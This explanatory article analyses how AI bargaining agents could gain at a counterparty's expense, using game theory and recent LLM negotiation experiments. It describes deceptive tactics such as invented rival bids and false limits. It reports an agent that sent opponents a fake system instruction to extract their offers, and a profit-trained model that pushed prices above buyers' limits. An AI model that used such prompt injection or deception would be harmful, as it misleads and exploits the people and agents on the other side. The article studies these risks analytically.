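# How AI Negotiators Could Exploit the Other Side: Game Theory, Experiments and Safeguards

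## Bargaining agents, and what counts as exploiting the other side

An AI negotiator, or bargaining agent, is a program that trades offers and messages with another party to reach a deal on someone's behalf. Current agents run on large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use such agents for supplier deals, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

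Economists study bargaining with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. An agent that understands the theory well could help two parties find a deal they would otherwise miss. It could also work out how badly the other side needs the deal and charge accordingly. Only experiments can show which of these happens, but their results are hard to interpret without some agreement on what counts as exploitation, a word people use loosely.

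Building such an agent requires a language model, a goal, some private limits and a channel to the other side. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) made most of their agents with a prompt alone. The prompt states the agent's role, the item (such as rice, soap or canned tuna), the worst price the agent may accept, what it knows about the other side's limit, a short persona and the rules. In each round, the model writes its reasoning, then a message to the other side, an action and, if the action is an offer, a price. If the buyer's bid reaches the seller's ask, the deal closes halfway between the two. After six rounds without a deal, both sides get nothing. The other side sees the message but not the reasoning, and nothing forces the two to match.

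An agent's instructions can also include game theory directly. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test for negotiating models, prompts a buyer agent to infer the seller's hidden characteristics from prices and wording, to choose the action with the highest expected payoff, and never to reveal its own limit in a message. An agent can therefore try to learn about the other side while hiding its own position simply because someone told it to. A human purchasing manager might well get the same instructions.

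An agent's principal is the person or firm it negotiates for, and the counterparty is the person or agent on the other side. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how the Claude models it develops should behave, makes the same distinction. In one of its examples, Claude negotiates for one person against an AI agent, possibly another copy of Claude, that negotiates for someone else.

An AI agent may bargain against a person, bargain against another agent, or advise a person who does the bargaining. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds of help in an experiment where 243 people traded colored chips in groups of three, assisted by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. An "advisor" proposed a move for the person to decide on, a "coach" commented on a move the person had drafted, and a "delegate" acted on the person's behalf. People with an advisor or a coach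 often changed or ignored the model's suggestions, so a scheme in the model's advice reaches the counterparty only if the person follows it.

Results from one setting may not hold in another. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply contracts, uses models on both sides so that differences in outcome come from the models and not from how people adapt to them. The study therefore doesn't show how a person would have done in place of one of the models.

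### A used car

Suppose a seller will take no less than $8,000 for a used car, and a buyer will pay up to $10,000. These are their reservation prices, the worst price each would accept rather than walk away. A reservation price usually depends on the party's outside option, which is what it gets if no deal is made. For example, a dealer may have offered the seller $8,000, and the buyer may be able to get an equally good car across town for $10,000. Negotiation textbooks call a party's best outside option its BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". If the dealer raises his offer to $8,700, the seller's reservation price rises with it, even though the car hasn't changed.

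The surplus is the total gain from the deal, here $10,000 minus $8,000, or $2,000. The price only determines how the two sides split it. With *b* for the buyer's reservation price, *s* for the seller's and *p* for the price, *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) puts the buyer's share at (*b* − *p*)/(*b* − *s*) and the seller's at (*p* − *s*)/(*b* − *s*). At $9,000, each gets half. At $9,600, the seller gets $1,600, or 80%, and the buyer gets $400. At $10,500, the buyer would be $500 worse off than with no deal.

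In real life, neither of them can do this arithmetic, because each knows only their own limit. Private information is any fact that bears on the deal and that only one party knows. One side can have more of it than the other, and Miceli-Barone and colleagues vary who knows what: both agents know both limits, only the seller does, only the buyer does, or each knows its own limit and a likely range for the other's. Private information can also be about things other than price limits. In the supply contracts of *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the buyer knows what kind of demand it faces, while the seller knows only how likely each kind is. In the car sale, the seller knows how the gearbox sounds on a cold morning, and the buyer knows that he starts a new job on Monday and has no other way to get there.

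Economists call a situation like this mixed-motive bargaining. Both parties prefer any price between $8,000 and $10,000 to walking away, but every extra dollar for one is a dollar less for the other. When they have more than one term to settle, they may also be able to increase the total surplus. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), agents bargain over a car with ten terms, including delivery, warranty and trade-in value. If our seller owns winter tires that he could sell for $50 and that the buyer values at $300, including them in the deal adds $250 to the surplus. Knowing what the other side wants can help an agent improve the deal for both parties or take more of the surplus for itself, so having that knowledge is not in itself exploitation.

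### Where hard bargaining ends

A car seller who says "The price is $9,700, and similar cars in town cost more" is engaged in hard bargaining if the statement is true. He asks for a large share, gives an honest reason and does not say how low he would go.

Deception means causing a false belief in the counterparty on purpose, by a lie or a misleading omission. A seller who says "Another buyer offered me $9,600 this morning" when no such buyer exists is deceiving the counterparty, because the invented outside option makes the seller's reservation price look $1,600 higher than it is. Purpose is hard to attribute to software, and Miceli-Barone and colleagues caution that words like "lying" and "believing" are metaphors when applied to their models. A workable reading is that a model deceives on purpose when it has the true figure in its prompt and produces a false one that serves its goal.

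Here, manipulation means influencing the other side through deception, pressure or a known weakness in how they decide, rather than through the merits of the offer. For example, someone negotiating over a car might say, "I gave up my whole Saturday for you, and now you want to argue over a few hundred dollars?" Every word may be true, but the sentence works through guilt and has no bearing on what the car is worth. Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three rough families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Some accounts require the influence to be hidden, which makes guilt trips hard to classify as manipulation because the victim usually notices them. The broad definition used here includes guilt trips, but it also makes every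 deceptive offer manipulative.

Exploitation means taking a larger share of the surplus because of a weakness in the counterparty's information, reasoning or software. For example, a buyer lets slip that his loan covers $10,000, so the seller asks for $9,900 and takes 95% of the surplus. The seller has exploited the buyer without lying to him or making him feel guilty. Exploitation is defined by the source of the gain, so it may or may not involve manipulation. If the seller tries to manipulate the buyer and the buyer dismisses it, that isn't exploitation, because the seller gains nothing from the attempt.

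In moral philosophy, "exploitation" usually implies unfairness, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) also notes an innocent use, as when a chess player exploits a hole in the opponent's defense. This wider sense is useful for reading experiments because it leaves the moral question open. The buyer who pays $9,900 is still $100 better off than without the deal, but most philosophers accept that a bargain can benefit both sides and still be unfair. John Locke thought a merchant could fairly charge more for corn in a town where famine had raised the price for everyone, but could not fairly charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that normally sells for £100. By that standard, an agent that infers one particular buyer's need and raises its price to match looks more like the anchor seller, although less is at stake.

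One disputed borderline case is bluffing about one's own limit. *Second Thoughts About Bluffing* (2015) discusses a house seller who names $90,000 as his absolute minimum when he would accept $80,000. By standard definitions this is a lie, because it is a deliberate false statement meant to deceive. The article argues that such bluffs typically are not lies and that the definitions need to be revised. *Shrewd Bargaining on the Moral Frontier* (Dees and Cramton, 1991) grounds the duty of honesty in trust that others will keep to the same rules, so the duty weakens where a negotiator has no grounds for such trust. Others compare the bluff with poker, where nobody who sits down to play can complain of being misled about the cards.

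The poker defense assumes that the other side knows the game, so it is weak when the buyer is naive, and probably weaker still when he does not realize that he is bargaining with software. Anthropic sets a stricter standard, under which Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests. That seems to rule out the false "$9,500" but allow the agent to keep the $8,000 to itself. A false statement about one's limit counts as deception here, whether or not it is wrong. Such a statement is often lawful because American law recognizes no general duty of good faith in negotiating commercial agreements, as MIT Sloan Management Review's *When Is It Legal to Lie in Negotiations?* explains.

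The other disputed case is silence. Miceli-Barone and colleagues score honesty from 0 to 4, with outright lies at 0, statements that mislead but are technically true at 1, and withholding without lying at 2, the neutral midpoint. A neutral score is sensible for withholding a price limit, which is what their scale concerns, but it would be generous to a seller who says nothing about a failing gearbox. Suppose the buyer would pay only $7,000 for a car in that state. His limit is then below the seller's, so no price benefits both of them, and a sale at $9,000 leaves him $2,000 worse off. Silence about the gearbox can therefore create a deal that should not exist, rather than affecting how the two share a gain, as silence about a price limit does. If the seller relies on the buyer assuming that the gearbox is sound, the omission is misleading and should be classed as deception. People disagree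 about how much a seller must volunteer when nobody asks.

### Who can lose

The counterparty is the obvious loser, and it can lose more than its share of the surplus. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, to maximize its profit as a seller. One version pushed the average price above the buyer's limit, which in the car sale would mean a price above $10,000. The buyer, a copy of the same model without this training, could have avoided these losses by refusing to buy.

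An agent can also hurt its own principal. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes an iPhone sale from a study of shopping agents, in which the buyer hoped to spend $500 and the buyer's agent agreed to $900. This can happen without any clever tactics by the seller. An agent may also give away private information, or hold out for $9,900 until the buyer leaves. Its principal then sells to the dealer for $8,000 and gets none of the surplus.

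Bargaining agents can also affect people who take no part in the negotiation. If the agents of two car dealers both learn to stop undercutting each other, every buyer in town pays more, including those who never negotiate with either agent. Agents can benefit others too. In the chip game, Zhu and colleagues found that players without AI help gained when other players delegated to the model, because it proposed better trades.

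### What would show strategic exploitation

Suppose a seller's agent closes the car deal at $9,800, taking 90% of the surplus. The agent may be skilled, or it may have been lucky, if it would have closed at $8,600 on another run. It may also have been stubborn. An agent that demands $9,800 from everyone will do well against wealthy buyers even if it understands nothing about them. Or the agent may just write well, so that buyers like it and concede.

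To exploit the other side through game-theoretic understanding, an agent must infer the other side's position, plan its moves on that inference, and gain because of it. In the car sale, the buyer asks twice whether he can have the car before Monday and raises his own offer without waiting for a reply. The agent concludes that he is in a hurry and can pay more, so it holds at $9,800 until Sunday evening, and the buyer gives in. Against a patient buyer with a limit of $8,600, the same agent should settle at perhaps $8,400. The stubborn agent would hold at $9,800 there too and lose the sale.

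Inference is the easiest part to check, because experimenters set the limits themselves and can compare them with what the agent writes in its reasoning. This falls short of proof, since a model's written reasoning may not be what drives its offers. To check planning, Cosentino and colleagues measure how far each new offer moves toward what the agent believes the other side wants, and whether it improves the agent's own position on the terms the agent cares about most. For example, a seller who offers earlier delivery and raises the price by $300 is using what he knows about the buyer to gain something, while offering earlier delivery for nothing in return would only accommodate the buyer.

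Testing whether a negotiator gains from knowing the other side's priorities requires comparing its results with and without that knowledge. Cosentino and colleagues gave a summary of the other side's priorities to neither party, the buyer, the seller or both, and ran the negotiation a hundred times in each condition. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B did not reliably do better with the summary, even though it identified the priorities correctly. This is a good reason not to treat evidence that a model inferred the other side's priorities as evidence that it exploited the other side.

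Some gains count as exploitation but still fail the test. In the competition that MIT Sloan describes, one agent sent its opponents a fake system instruction that told them to list their offers from opening to final and assured them that the agent would not see the answers. Opposing agents complied. Learning an opponent's limit this way exploits a software flaw and requires no theory of bargaining, though an agent that then planned its offers around that limit would be using strategy.

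## How game theory says one side can gain at the other's expense

The buyer and seller of the used car have $2,000 to divide, and each would take a small part of it rather than lose the deal. Since the 1950s, game theorists have worked out several ways one party can end up with most of the money. Some involve no deception. Others work only if the other party believes something it has no good reason to believe, so these should work less well as negotiators get better at reasoning.

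In this literature, a rational party draws the conclusions its information supports, expects the other side to do the same, and picks the action with the highest expected payoff. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither party can gain by changing only its own strategy. People and language models often fall short of this standard of rationality, so the theoretical results are best read as benchmarks to compare experiments against.

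### Splitting a surplus that both sides can see

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two bargainers who are highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's preferences. He listed conditions that a sensible agreement should meet, without modelling the bargainers' offers, and proved that only one agreement meets them all. No other available deal may leave both parties better off, and two parties in mirror-image positions must gain equally. If the parties would settle on a certain deal, they must also still settle on it when some of the other deals become unavailable.

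The agreement that meets these conditions maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over what each would get without a deal. For the car, the product is (*p* − 8,000) × (10,000 − *p*). At $9,600 it is 1,600 × 400, or 640,000. It peaks at $9,000, where it is 1,000 × 1,000, or one million.

When the two sides are dividing money, the result is almost obvious, because every dollar one side gives up goes to the other, so their positions are symmetrical. For less symmetrical bargains, Nash's proof rescales each side's gains so that the deal with the largest product is at (1, 1). No available deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2, so all of them fit inside a symmetrical square with (1, 1) on its edge. If every point in that square were available, the parties would have to choose (1, 1). By the condition about unchosen options, removing the unavailable points doesn't change that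 choice.

In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) replaced Nash's list of conditions with a different one and got a different unique solution. The difference hardly matters in the car sale, since any rule that treats the parties alike and wastes nothing gives $9,000.

Nash measured gains in utility, a numerical scale of how much a person wants each outcome, risks included. Attitudes to risk can therefore shift the price even when neither side misleads the other. Suppose each extra dollar saved matters less to the buyer than the one before, so that his utility grows with the square root of his gain. The product then peaks when he gains about $667, at a price of $9,333. This buyer is reluctant to risk the deal for a slightly better price, so he pays more than a buyer who values every dollar equally.

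Now suppose the buyer lies and persuades the seller that he can get an equally good car across town for $9,000. The seller thinks the surplus is only $1,000, and the product (*p* − 8,000) × (9,000 − *p*) peaks at $8,500. The buyer actually gains $1,500, or 75% of the true surplus. Every $100 that he takes off his apparent limit lowers the price by $50. But he doesn't know the seller's limit, so he risks going too far and losing the deal. If he claims a limit of $7,900, the seller concludes that no deal is possible and calls the dealer.

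Nash's assumptions rule out this lie, because his bargainers already know each other's preferences. The $8,500 price comes from putting a false belief into his formula, which doesn't explain why a rational seller would hold that belief. In Nash's 1950 model, each party can hurt the other only by refusing the deal. He added threats in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953).

### Patience and rival offers

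Nash's solution gives a price but doesn't describe the bargaining that leads to it. Ariel Rubinstein modeled that process in 1982. *Binding Agreements I* (Ray, 2006) describes his game as two people dividing a cake of size 1. One proposes a division and the other accepts or rejects it. After a rejection they swap roles, with no limit on the number of rounds, but both lose something with each delay.

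A discount factor is the fraction of a gain's value that remains when the gain comes one round later. Suppose the seller is about to move abroad, while the buyer can borrow his sister's car for a while. The buyer's discount factor is 0.9, so a gain of $100 one round later is worth $90 to him now. The seller's is 0.8. Because the buyer proposes first, his factor is labeled *d*₁ and the seller's *d*₂.

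Let *x* be the share of the surplus that the buyer keeps whenever he proposes, and *y* the share that the seller keeps whenever he proposes. A seller who rejects an offer gets *y* one round later, which is worth *d*₂*y* to him now. The buyer therefore offers him exactly that much:

1 − *x* = *d*₂*y*

When the seller proposes, the same reasoning gives

1 − *y* = *d*₁*x*

Combining the equations gives 1 − *x* = *d*₂(1 − *d*₁*x*), and so

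*x* = (1 − *d*₂) / (1 − *d*₁*d*₂)

With 0.9 and 0.8, this is 0.2/0.28, or about 71%. The buyer offers $8,571 and the seller accepts at once. If the seller had made the first offer, he would have asked for $8,714, so going first is worth about $143.

The seller could announce that he will refuse anything below $9,000. In Rubinstein's solution, this announcement has no effect, because once the buyer offers $8,571, the best the seller can expect from refusing is $8,714 a round later, which is worth no more to him than $8,571 now. The derivation above assumes that each party proposes the same split every time. Rubinstein proved without this assumption that there is no other equilibrium. Rasmusen (2001) calls that proof difficult and points to a simpler one by John Sutton and Avner Shaked. Schweighofer‐Kodritsch (2018), in *Time Preferences and Bargaining*, showed that the equilibrium is still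 unique and efficient for people with a present bias, who give extra weight to getting things now.

Software can exchange offers in seconds, so another round adds very little delay. As rounds get shorter, the advantage of going first disappears, but the advantage of patience remains. If the two parties' relative patience stays the same, the buyer's share approaches ln 0.8/(ln 0.8 + ln 0.9), or about 68%. If they are equally patient, it approaches one half, which again gives Nash's $9,000.

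An impatient buyer gains if the seller thinks he is patient. Suppose the buyer's real discount factor is 0.8, the same as the seller's. If the seller knows this, the price is $8,889. If the seller believes the buyer's factor is 0.9, he accepts $8,571, because he expects to do no better by waiting. The seller's mistake saves the buyer a little under $320.

Rubinstein (1985), in *A Bargaining Model with Incomplete Information About Time Preferences*, analyzed a version in which one party does not know whether the other is patient or impatient. The outcome depends on the uninformed party's initial beliefs. A seller who thinks that most buyers are patient does best to settle at the patient buyer's price, since holding out for more usually wastes time. An impatient buyer then gets that price without saying anything, and the seller earns less from this buyer than he could have, even though his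 reasoning was sound.

A rival offer can also raise the price, but its effect differs between the two models. In Nash's solution, each side's gain is measured from its outside option. If the buyer believes that a dealer has offered the seller $9,000, the price moves to $9,500, the midpoint between $9,000 and $10,000. With alternating offers, the dealer's bid matters only if the seller would do better by taking it than by continuing to bargain. Suppose the car is worth $8,000 to the seller and he claims that a dealer will pay $8,400. The buyer can ignore the claim, since the seller would get $8,571 by bargaining. If the seller claims $9,000 and the buyer believes him, the buyer has to match it. To raise the price in this model, an invented bid has to be higher than the price the seller would get anyway but below the buyer's limit.

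### Tying one's own hands

More time and better alternatives help a bargainer. Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that fewer options can help even more: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself."

His example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. Paying $16,001 would now cost him $21,001 in total, so it is true when he says he will go no higher. The seller can take $16,000 or keep the house.

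The car buyer could bet $2,000 that he will not pay more than $8,050. At $8,051, the car would cost him $10,051 including the lost bet, which is more than the $10,000 it is worth to him, so he would rather walk away. The seller can get $8,000 from the dealer, so accepting $8,050 leaves the seller $50 better off. The buyer keeps $1,950, or 97.5% of the surplus, without lying.

The bet works only if the seller can see it, understands it and believes that it binds the buyer. The buyer must also move first. If the seller has already bound himself to $9,900, the buyer's bet prevents a deal. *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (2008) found that when both parties can bind themselves with certainty, either one of them takes everything or they are likely to clash. The buyer also has to set his ceiling above the seller's limit, so commitment is most useful to a party that has already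 worked out the other side's limit. Schelling also acknowledged that a seller might refuse out of spite at being cornered.

The bet has another weakness. The person who holds it gets nothing if the car sells for $8,050, so the seller can offer him $100 to cancel it. The buyer can make this harder by betting with many people, or with someone the seller cannot reach.

People who sell for a living more often stake their reputation. A dealer who says "If I did it for you, I'd have to do it for everyone" is credible if other customers will hear about the price. Someone selling his only car can't credibly say this. The figure also needs a rationale, since a buyer who insists on exactly $8,050 will have trouble explaining why he won't pay $8,060. A published price guide would help him justify his figure, but the seller could then argue that the same guide allows a higher one. Schelling noted that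 a good way to undo an opponent's commitment is to show him that a concession would be consistent with it.

One of Schelling's devices was the bargaining agent, whose instructions must be hard to change and visible to the other side. For example, a buyer has a firm position if the seller knows that the buyer's board has authorized only $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. An AI agent's principal can make its instructions hard to change by having software block any offer above a ceiling. Making them visible is harder, because the counterparty normally sees only the agent's messages, and any agent can write "I am not authorized to go above $8,050." To turn that sentence into a commitment, the principal would need some way to prove what the agent can and cannot do.

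Intelligence is no clear advantage here. Schelling thought that a sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as stubborn as someone who really is, because the other side expects him to concede when that is in his interest. The same should hold for an agent that is known to reason well. In practice, few commitments are absolute. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2024) models a commitment as a cost of backing down that depends on what a party has demanded. The parties then either make compatible demands and agree at once, or make incompatible ones and settle later, after costly concessions.

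### When neither side knows the other's limit

Chatterjee and Samuelson's *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983) analyzes a sale in which each party knows its own limit but can only estimate the other's. Each submits one sealed price. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the midpoint. Otherwise there is no sale. Miceli-Barone and colleagues gave their language models the same midpoint rule.

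Suppose that each limit is equally likely to fall anywhere between $7,000 and $11,000. On a scale where $7,000 is 0 and $11,000 is 1, our seller's limit *s* is 0.25 and our buyer's limit *b* is 0.75. Chatterjee and Samuelson found an equilibrium, which Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, give as

ask = (2/3)*s* + 1/4

bid = (2/3)*b* + 1/12

The seller asks $8,667 and the buyer bids $9,333. Each misstates his limit by $667, so the distortions cancel and the car sells for $9,000.

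The seller gains more on average by asking $8,667 than by honestly asking $8,000. Against buyers who follow this strategy, the honest ask would lead to a sale 75% of the time, with an average gain of $500 per sale, for an expected gain of $375. Asking $8,667 lowers the chance of a sale to 50% but doubles the average gain per sale to $1,000, which raises the expected gain to $500.

Some worthwhile deals fail because the formulas produce a sale only if the buyer's limit exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4 of the range, here $1,000. Suppose the seller's limit is $8,600 and the buyer's is $9,400. The seller asks $9,067 and the buyer bids $8,933, so there is no sale and they lose an $800 surplus they could have shared. About 44% of worthwhile deals fail this way. These are the deals with the least to gain, so the share of surplus lost is smaller. The average surplus available is 1/6 of the range,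 counting zero where no deal makes sense, and the parties realize 9/64 of the range, or about 84% of what is available.

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no change of rules can recover any of the missing 16% in this example. Their general theorem covers one buyer, one seller and one object. Each party knows its own limit and treats the other's as an independent random draw. Each limit can fall anywhere in a continuous range, and the two ranges overlap. Both parties are risk-neutral, and their wealth does not affect how much they value the object. Either may refuse to take part, and no outsider adds money. Under these assumptions, no bargaining procedure has an equilibrium in which the parties trade whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

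A result called the revelation principle means that the proof only has to cover procedures in which both parties report their limits honestly. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, a mediator could ask both parties for their limits, work out what each would have done in the game, and impose the resulting outcome. Neither party would have a reason to lie to the mediator, because lying would amount to departing from a strategy that was already the best one available.

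One way to get honest reports is to keep each party's report from affecting its own price. The seller receives the buyer's limit, $10,000, and the buyer pays the seller's limit, $8,000. Neither can gain by lying, but each collects the entire $2,000 surplus, so someone has to supply the second $2,000. The theorem shows that no arrangement works with a smaller average subsidy. With limits spread from $7,000 to $11,000, the smallest sufficient subsidy is about $667 per negotiation, which equals the two parties' combined gain from perfectly efficient trade.

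A party with a secret limit can therefore profit from the secret even when the counterparty reasons perfectly, but the two of them lose some deals as a result. If they can only trade through a broker, the broker can profit too. Myerson and Satterthwaite worked out the broker's best strategy for the same example, and it allows a sale only when the buyer's limit is above the seller's by at least half the range. Our buyer and seller just meet this condition. The broker charges the buyer $10,000, pays the seller $8,000 and keeps the whole surplus. Over all possible pairs, half of the available surplus is lost and the broker gets half of what is left. A marketplace that controls the only channel between buyers and sellers would have the same incentive.

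The theorem's result does not hold under all conditions. If the seller's limit could only be $8,000 or $11,000, and the buyer's only $7,000 or $10,000, a fixed price of $9,000 that either side may refuse would produce every worthwhile sale. Even a small chance of values in between brings the problem back. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) showed that efficient trade is possible if the object's value to a party varies with that party's wealth, and if preferences do not respond too strongly to the private information. Competition also helps. A version of that paper lists several earlier proofs that trade approaches full efficiency as the number of buyers and sellers grows.

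Contracts with many terms may be easier to negotiate than a single price. According to *A Theory of Efficient Negotiations* (Jackson, Sonnenschein and Xing, 2016), the parties reach efficient agreements in every equilibrium if they know enough about the total surplus and can make sufficiently varied offers. This result applies better to a car sale that includes delivery dates and winter tires than to one where only the price is negotiable.

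Parties who can keep haggling may complete some of the sales that a single sealed offer would lose, but this takes longer. In the model in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (1984), the parties have to reveal something about their limits before they can agree, and trade often comes only after a delay that makes the deal worth less to them. A buyer who waits two days gives better evidence of his patience than one who says he is in no hurry.

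### Why a rational listener discounts talk

A statement that is free to make and that nobody can check is called cheap talk. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, found that when the speaker knows more than the listener and wants something slightly different, the speaker in equilibrium reveals only a range in which the truth lies. Kono and Kandori (2021), in their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected errors in the original proof that such equilibria exist, so the theorem stands.

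Suppose the car buyer asks a mechanic how much to set aside for repairs. The true cost is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $2,000. The buyer wants to budget exactly the true cost, while the mechanic, who will do the work, wants the budget to be $200 higher. For each of them, the harm grows with the square of the difference between the actual budget and the one they prefer.

If the buyer believed exact figures, the mechanic would add $200 to each one. The buyer would learn to subtract $200, the mechanic would add more, and exact figures would soon convey no information. The mechanic can still convey some information with two vague messages, "minor repairs" if the cost is below $600 and "major repairs" if it is above. The buyer budgets the average for each range, $300 or $1,300. At a true cost of exactly $600, the mechanic wants a budget of $800, which is $500 away from both figures,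 so he has no reason to shift the boundary.

The mechanic could credibly distinguish four grades of repair if he wanted only $50 extra, but nothing he said would be informative if he wanted $500 or more. Crawford and Sobel showed more generally that talk can be more informative when the two parties' preferences are closer.

On price, the interests of buyer and seller are almost completely opposed. Suppose a seller says that another buyer offered $9,600 this morning, and that one seller in five really has such an offer. If every seller makes the claim, the probability that the offer is real stays at 20%, and a rational buyer ignores the claim. If only half of the sellers without an offer lied, the claim would raise the probability to 33%. But if the claim influenced buyers, the other sellers without an offer would be tempted to make it too. Both parties do have an interest in closing a deal,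 which probably leaves room for vague but truthful messages such as "I'd like to sell this week."

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of verifiable disclosure, in which a party can withhold information but cannot lie. In those models, a buyer can learn from a seller's silence. A seller with an excellent gearbox will show the garage report, so a buyer who sees no report assumes the gearbox is less than excellent. Sellers with good gearboxes then have a reason to show their reports too, and so on down, until only sellers with the worst gearboxes stay silent. This protects the buyer only if he knows that the seller has a report. If the seller may not have had the car checked, silence can hide a failing gearbox even from a rational buyer.

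Proof can also make a bargain more efficient. *The Role of Strategic Information Transmission in a Bargaining Model* (Black and Bulkley, 1987) found that both parties may be unwilling to reveal their limits outright, but that both gain if each can send a verifiable signal that narrows down its limit. For example, the car buyer might show a bank letter confirming that his loan covers at least $9,000.

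### Which gains need a gullible or limited counterparty

A fully rational counterparty still gets a worse deal against a party with real patience, a real outside option or a secret limit, and it loses most to a visible commitment. In Schelling's house-sale example, the seller gives in because he understands the buyer's bet. A seller who didn't understand it would hold out and lose the sale, so a buyer who expected this would have no reason to make the bet. A more capable counterparty is therefore no safer from commitment tactics and may be more vulnerable to them.

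Most of these gains are not exploitation in the sense used here. A patient buyer gains from his circumstances, not from a flaw in the seller's reasoning. Profiting from a secret limit is exploitation because the profit comes from a gap in the other side's information, although both sides do this to each other in the sealed-offer game. Commitment comes close to manipulation because it works by pressure, though it involves no false belief.

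Inventing rival bids, lying about one's limit and merely claiming to be patient work only if the other side believes claims made without evidence. Being rational doesn't fully protect a buyer from these tactics, because one who reasons carefully but underestimates how often sellers lie will still overpay.

The sealed-offer game shows how much a trusting counterparty can lose. Suppose the buyer always bids his true limit and the seller knows this. The seller's best ask rises from $8,667 to $9,000, and his expected gain rises from $500 to $750. A buyer with a limit of $10,000 now pays $9,500 for the car instead of $9,000, although the seller has learned only that the buyer will bid his limit, not what it is.

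## The dilemmas of hard bargaining: concealment, threats and repeated dealings

Concealing one's position and demanding a lot protects a negotiator from overpaying like the trusting buyer in the sealed-offer game. But when both sides bargain this way, they miss trades that would have helped them both, and some negotiations end without a deal.

### Saying what one wants

Negotiators create value by telling each other what they care about most, but each can use what the other says to claim more of that value. David Lax and James Sebenius called this problem the negotiator's dilemma in *The Manager as Negotiator* (1986).

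Suppose the buyer and seller have agreed on $9,000 for the car and have two things left to settle. The buyer wants the car earlier than planned. Each day earlier, up to ten, is worth $60 to him and costs the seller $20. The seller is moving abroad and wants to store furniture in the buyer's empty garage. Each month of storage, up to ten, is worth $60 to the seller and costs the buyer $20.

If both are open about how much they care about each issue, they agree on ten days and ten months. Each gains $600 and gives up $200, so he is $400 better off. If both hide this, they might meet halfway on each issue, leaving each only $200 better off. If only the buyer is open, the seller knows what both of them want and can work out the full trade alone. He then offers the early date in return for ten months of storage and an extra $300.

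| | Seller is open | Seller conceals |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer is open** | $400 each | Buyer $100, seller $700 |
| **Buyer conceals** | Buyer $700, seller $100 | $200 each |

The buyer and the seller each gain more by concealing, whatever the other does. So both conceal, and they lose half of the $800 they could have shared. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Real negotiators have options that the table leaves out. They can disclose a little at a time and stop if they get nothing back. They can also make several offers at once that are equally good for themselves, as Harvard Program on Negotiation's *value creation* page suggests. For example, the buyer could ask for the early date and offer either ten months of storage plus $100, or no storage plus $300. Both packages leave him $300 better off. If the seller picks the first, he reveals that storage is worth more than $200 to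 him. The buyer has revealed what storage costs him and that he wants the car early, but not how much the early date is worth to him.

### When both sides demand too much

When only the price is open, the parties have no other terms to trade, and the danger is that their demands will be incompatible. Suppose each can make a hard demand for $1,500 of the $2,000 surplus or a soft demand for $500. A hard seller insists on $9,500 and a hard buyer on $8,500. If only one party is hard, that party gets its price. If both are soft, they split the surplus evenly at $9,000. If both are hard, they make no deal and gain nothing.

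| | Seller is hard | Seller is soft |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer is hard** | $0 each | Buyer $1,500, seller $500 |
| **Buyer is soft** | Buyer $500, seller $1,500 | $1,000 each |

This is a version of Chicken, a game named after the contest in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. Each party does best by being hard if the other is soft, and soft if the other is hard. The game therefore has an equilibrium in which only the seller is hard and another in which only the buyer is, and each party prefers the one in which it is the hard one.

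It also has an equilibrium in which both choose at random. Let *q* be the probability that the other side is hard. The expected gains are

hard: 1,500(1 − *q*)

soft: 500*q* + 1,000(1 − *q*) = 1,000 − 500*q*

A party is willing to choose at random only if both options pay the same, which requires *q* = 1/2. Each side then bargains hard half the time, and a quarter of negotiations fail. Each side expects $750, compared with $1,000 if both were always soft. Neither has misjudged the other, so better reasoning alone would not recover the $250 difference.

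The parties could agree beforehand to settle at $9,000, but only if both see this as an improvement. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that each player in Chicken may expect the other to swerve, and then neither wants to settle by a fair lottery. A seller who is sure that the buyer will give in expects to gain $1,500, so an even split looks to him like a $500 loss. He also has a reason to claim to be sure when he isn't.

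### The race to commit

A party that visibly commits to a hard demand first can expect the other side to give in. If both sides know this, each wants to commit before the other. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, worries that advanced AI systems could get caught in such a race. His argument concerns "consequentialists", meaning agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore how their options came about. Such an agent accepts $500 from a counterparty that has locked in a demand for $1,500, because $500 is better than nothing. It accepts even when the counterparty cornered it on purpose, which gives later counterparties a reason to do the same.

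An agent in a hurry also commits before it has learned the other side's limit, so it may demand too much and lose the deal. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems, describes a further risk in which two AIs each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource. Because each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either sees the other's commitment, and together claim 120%.

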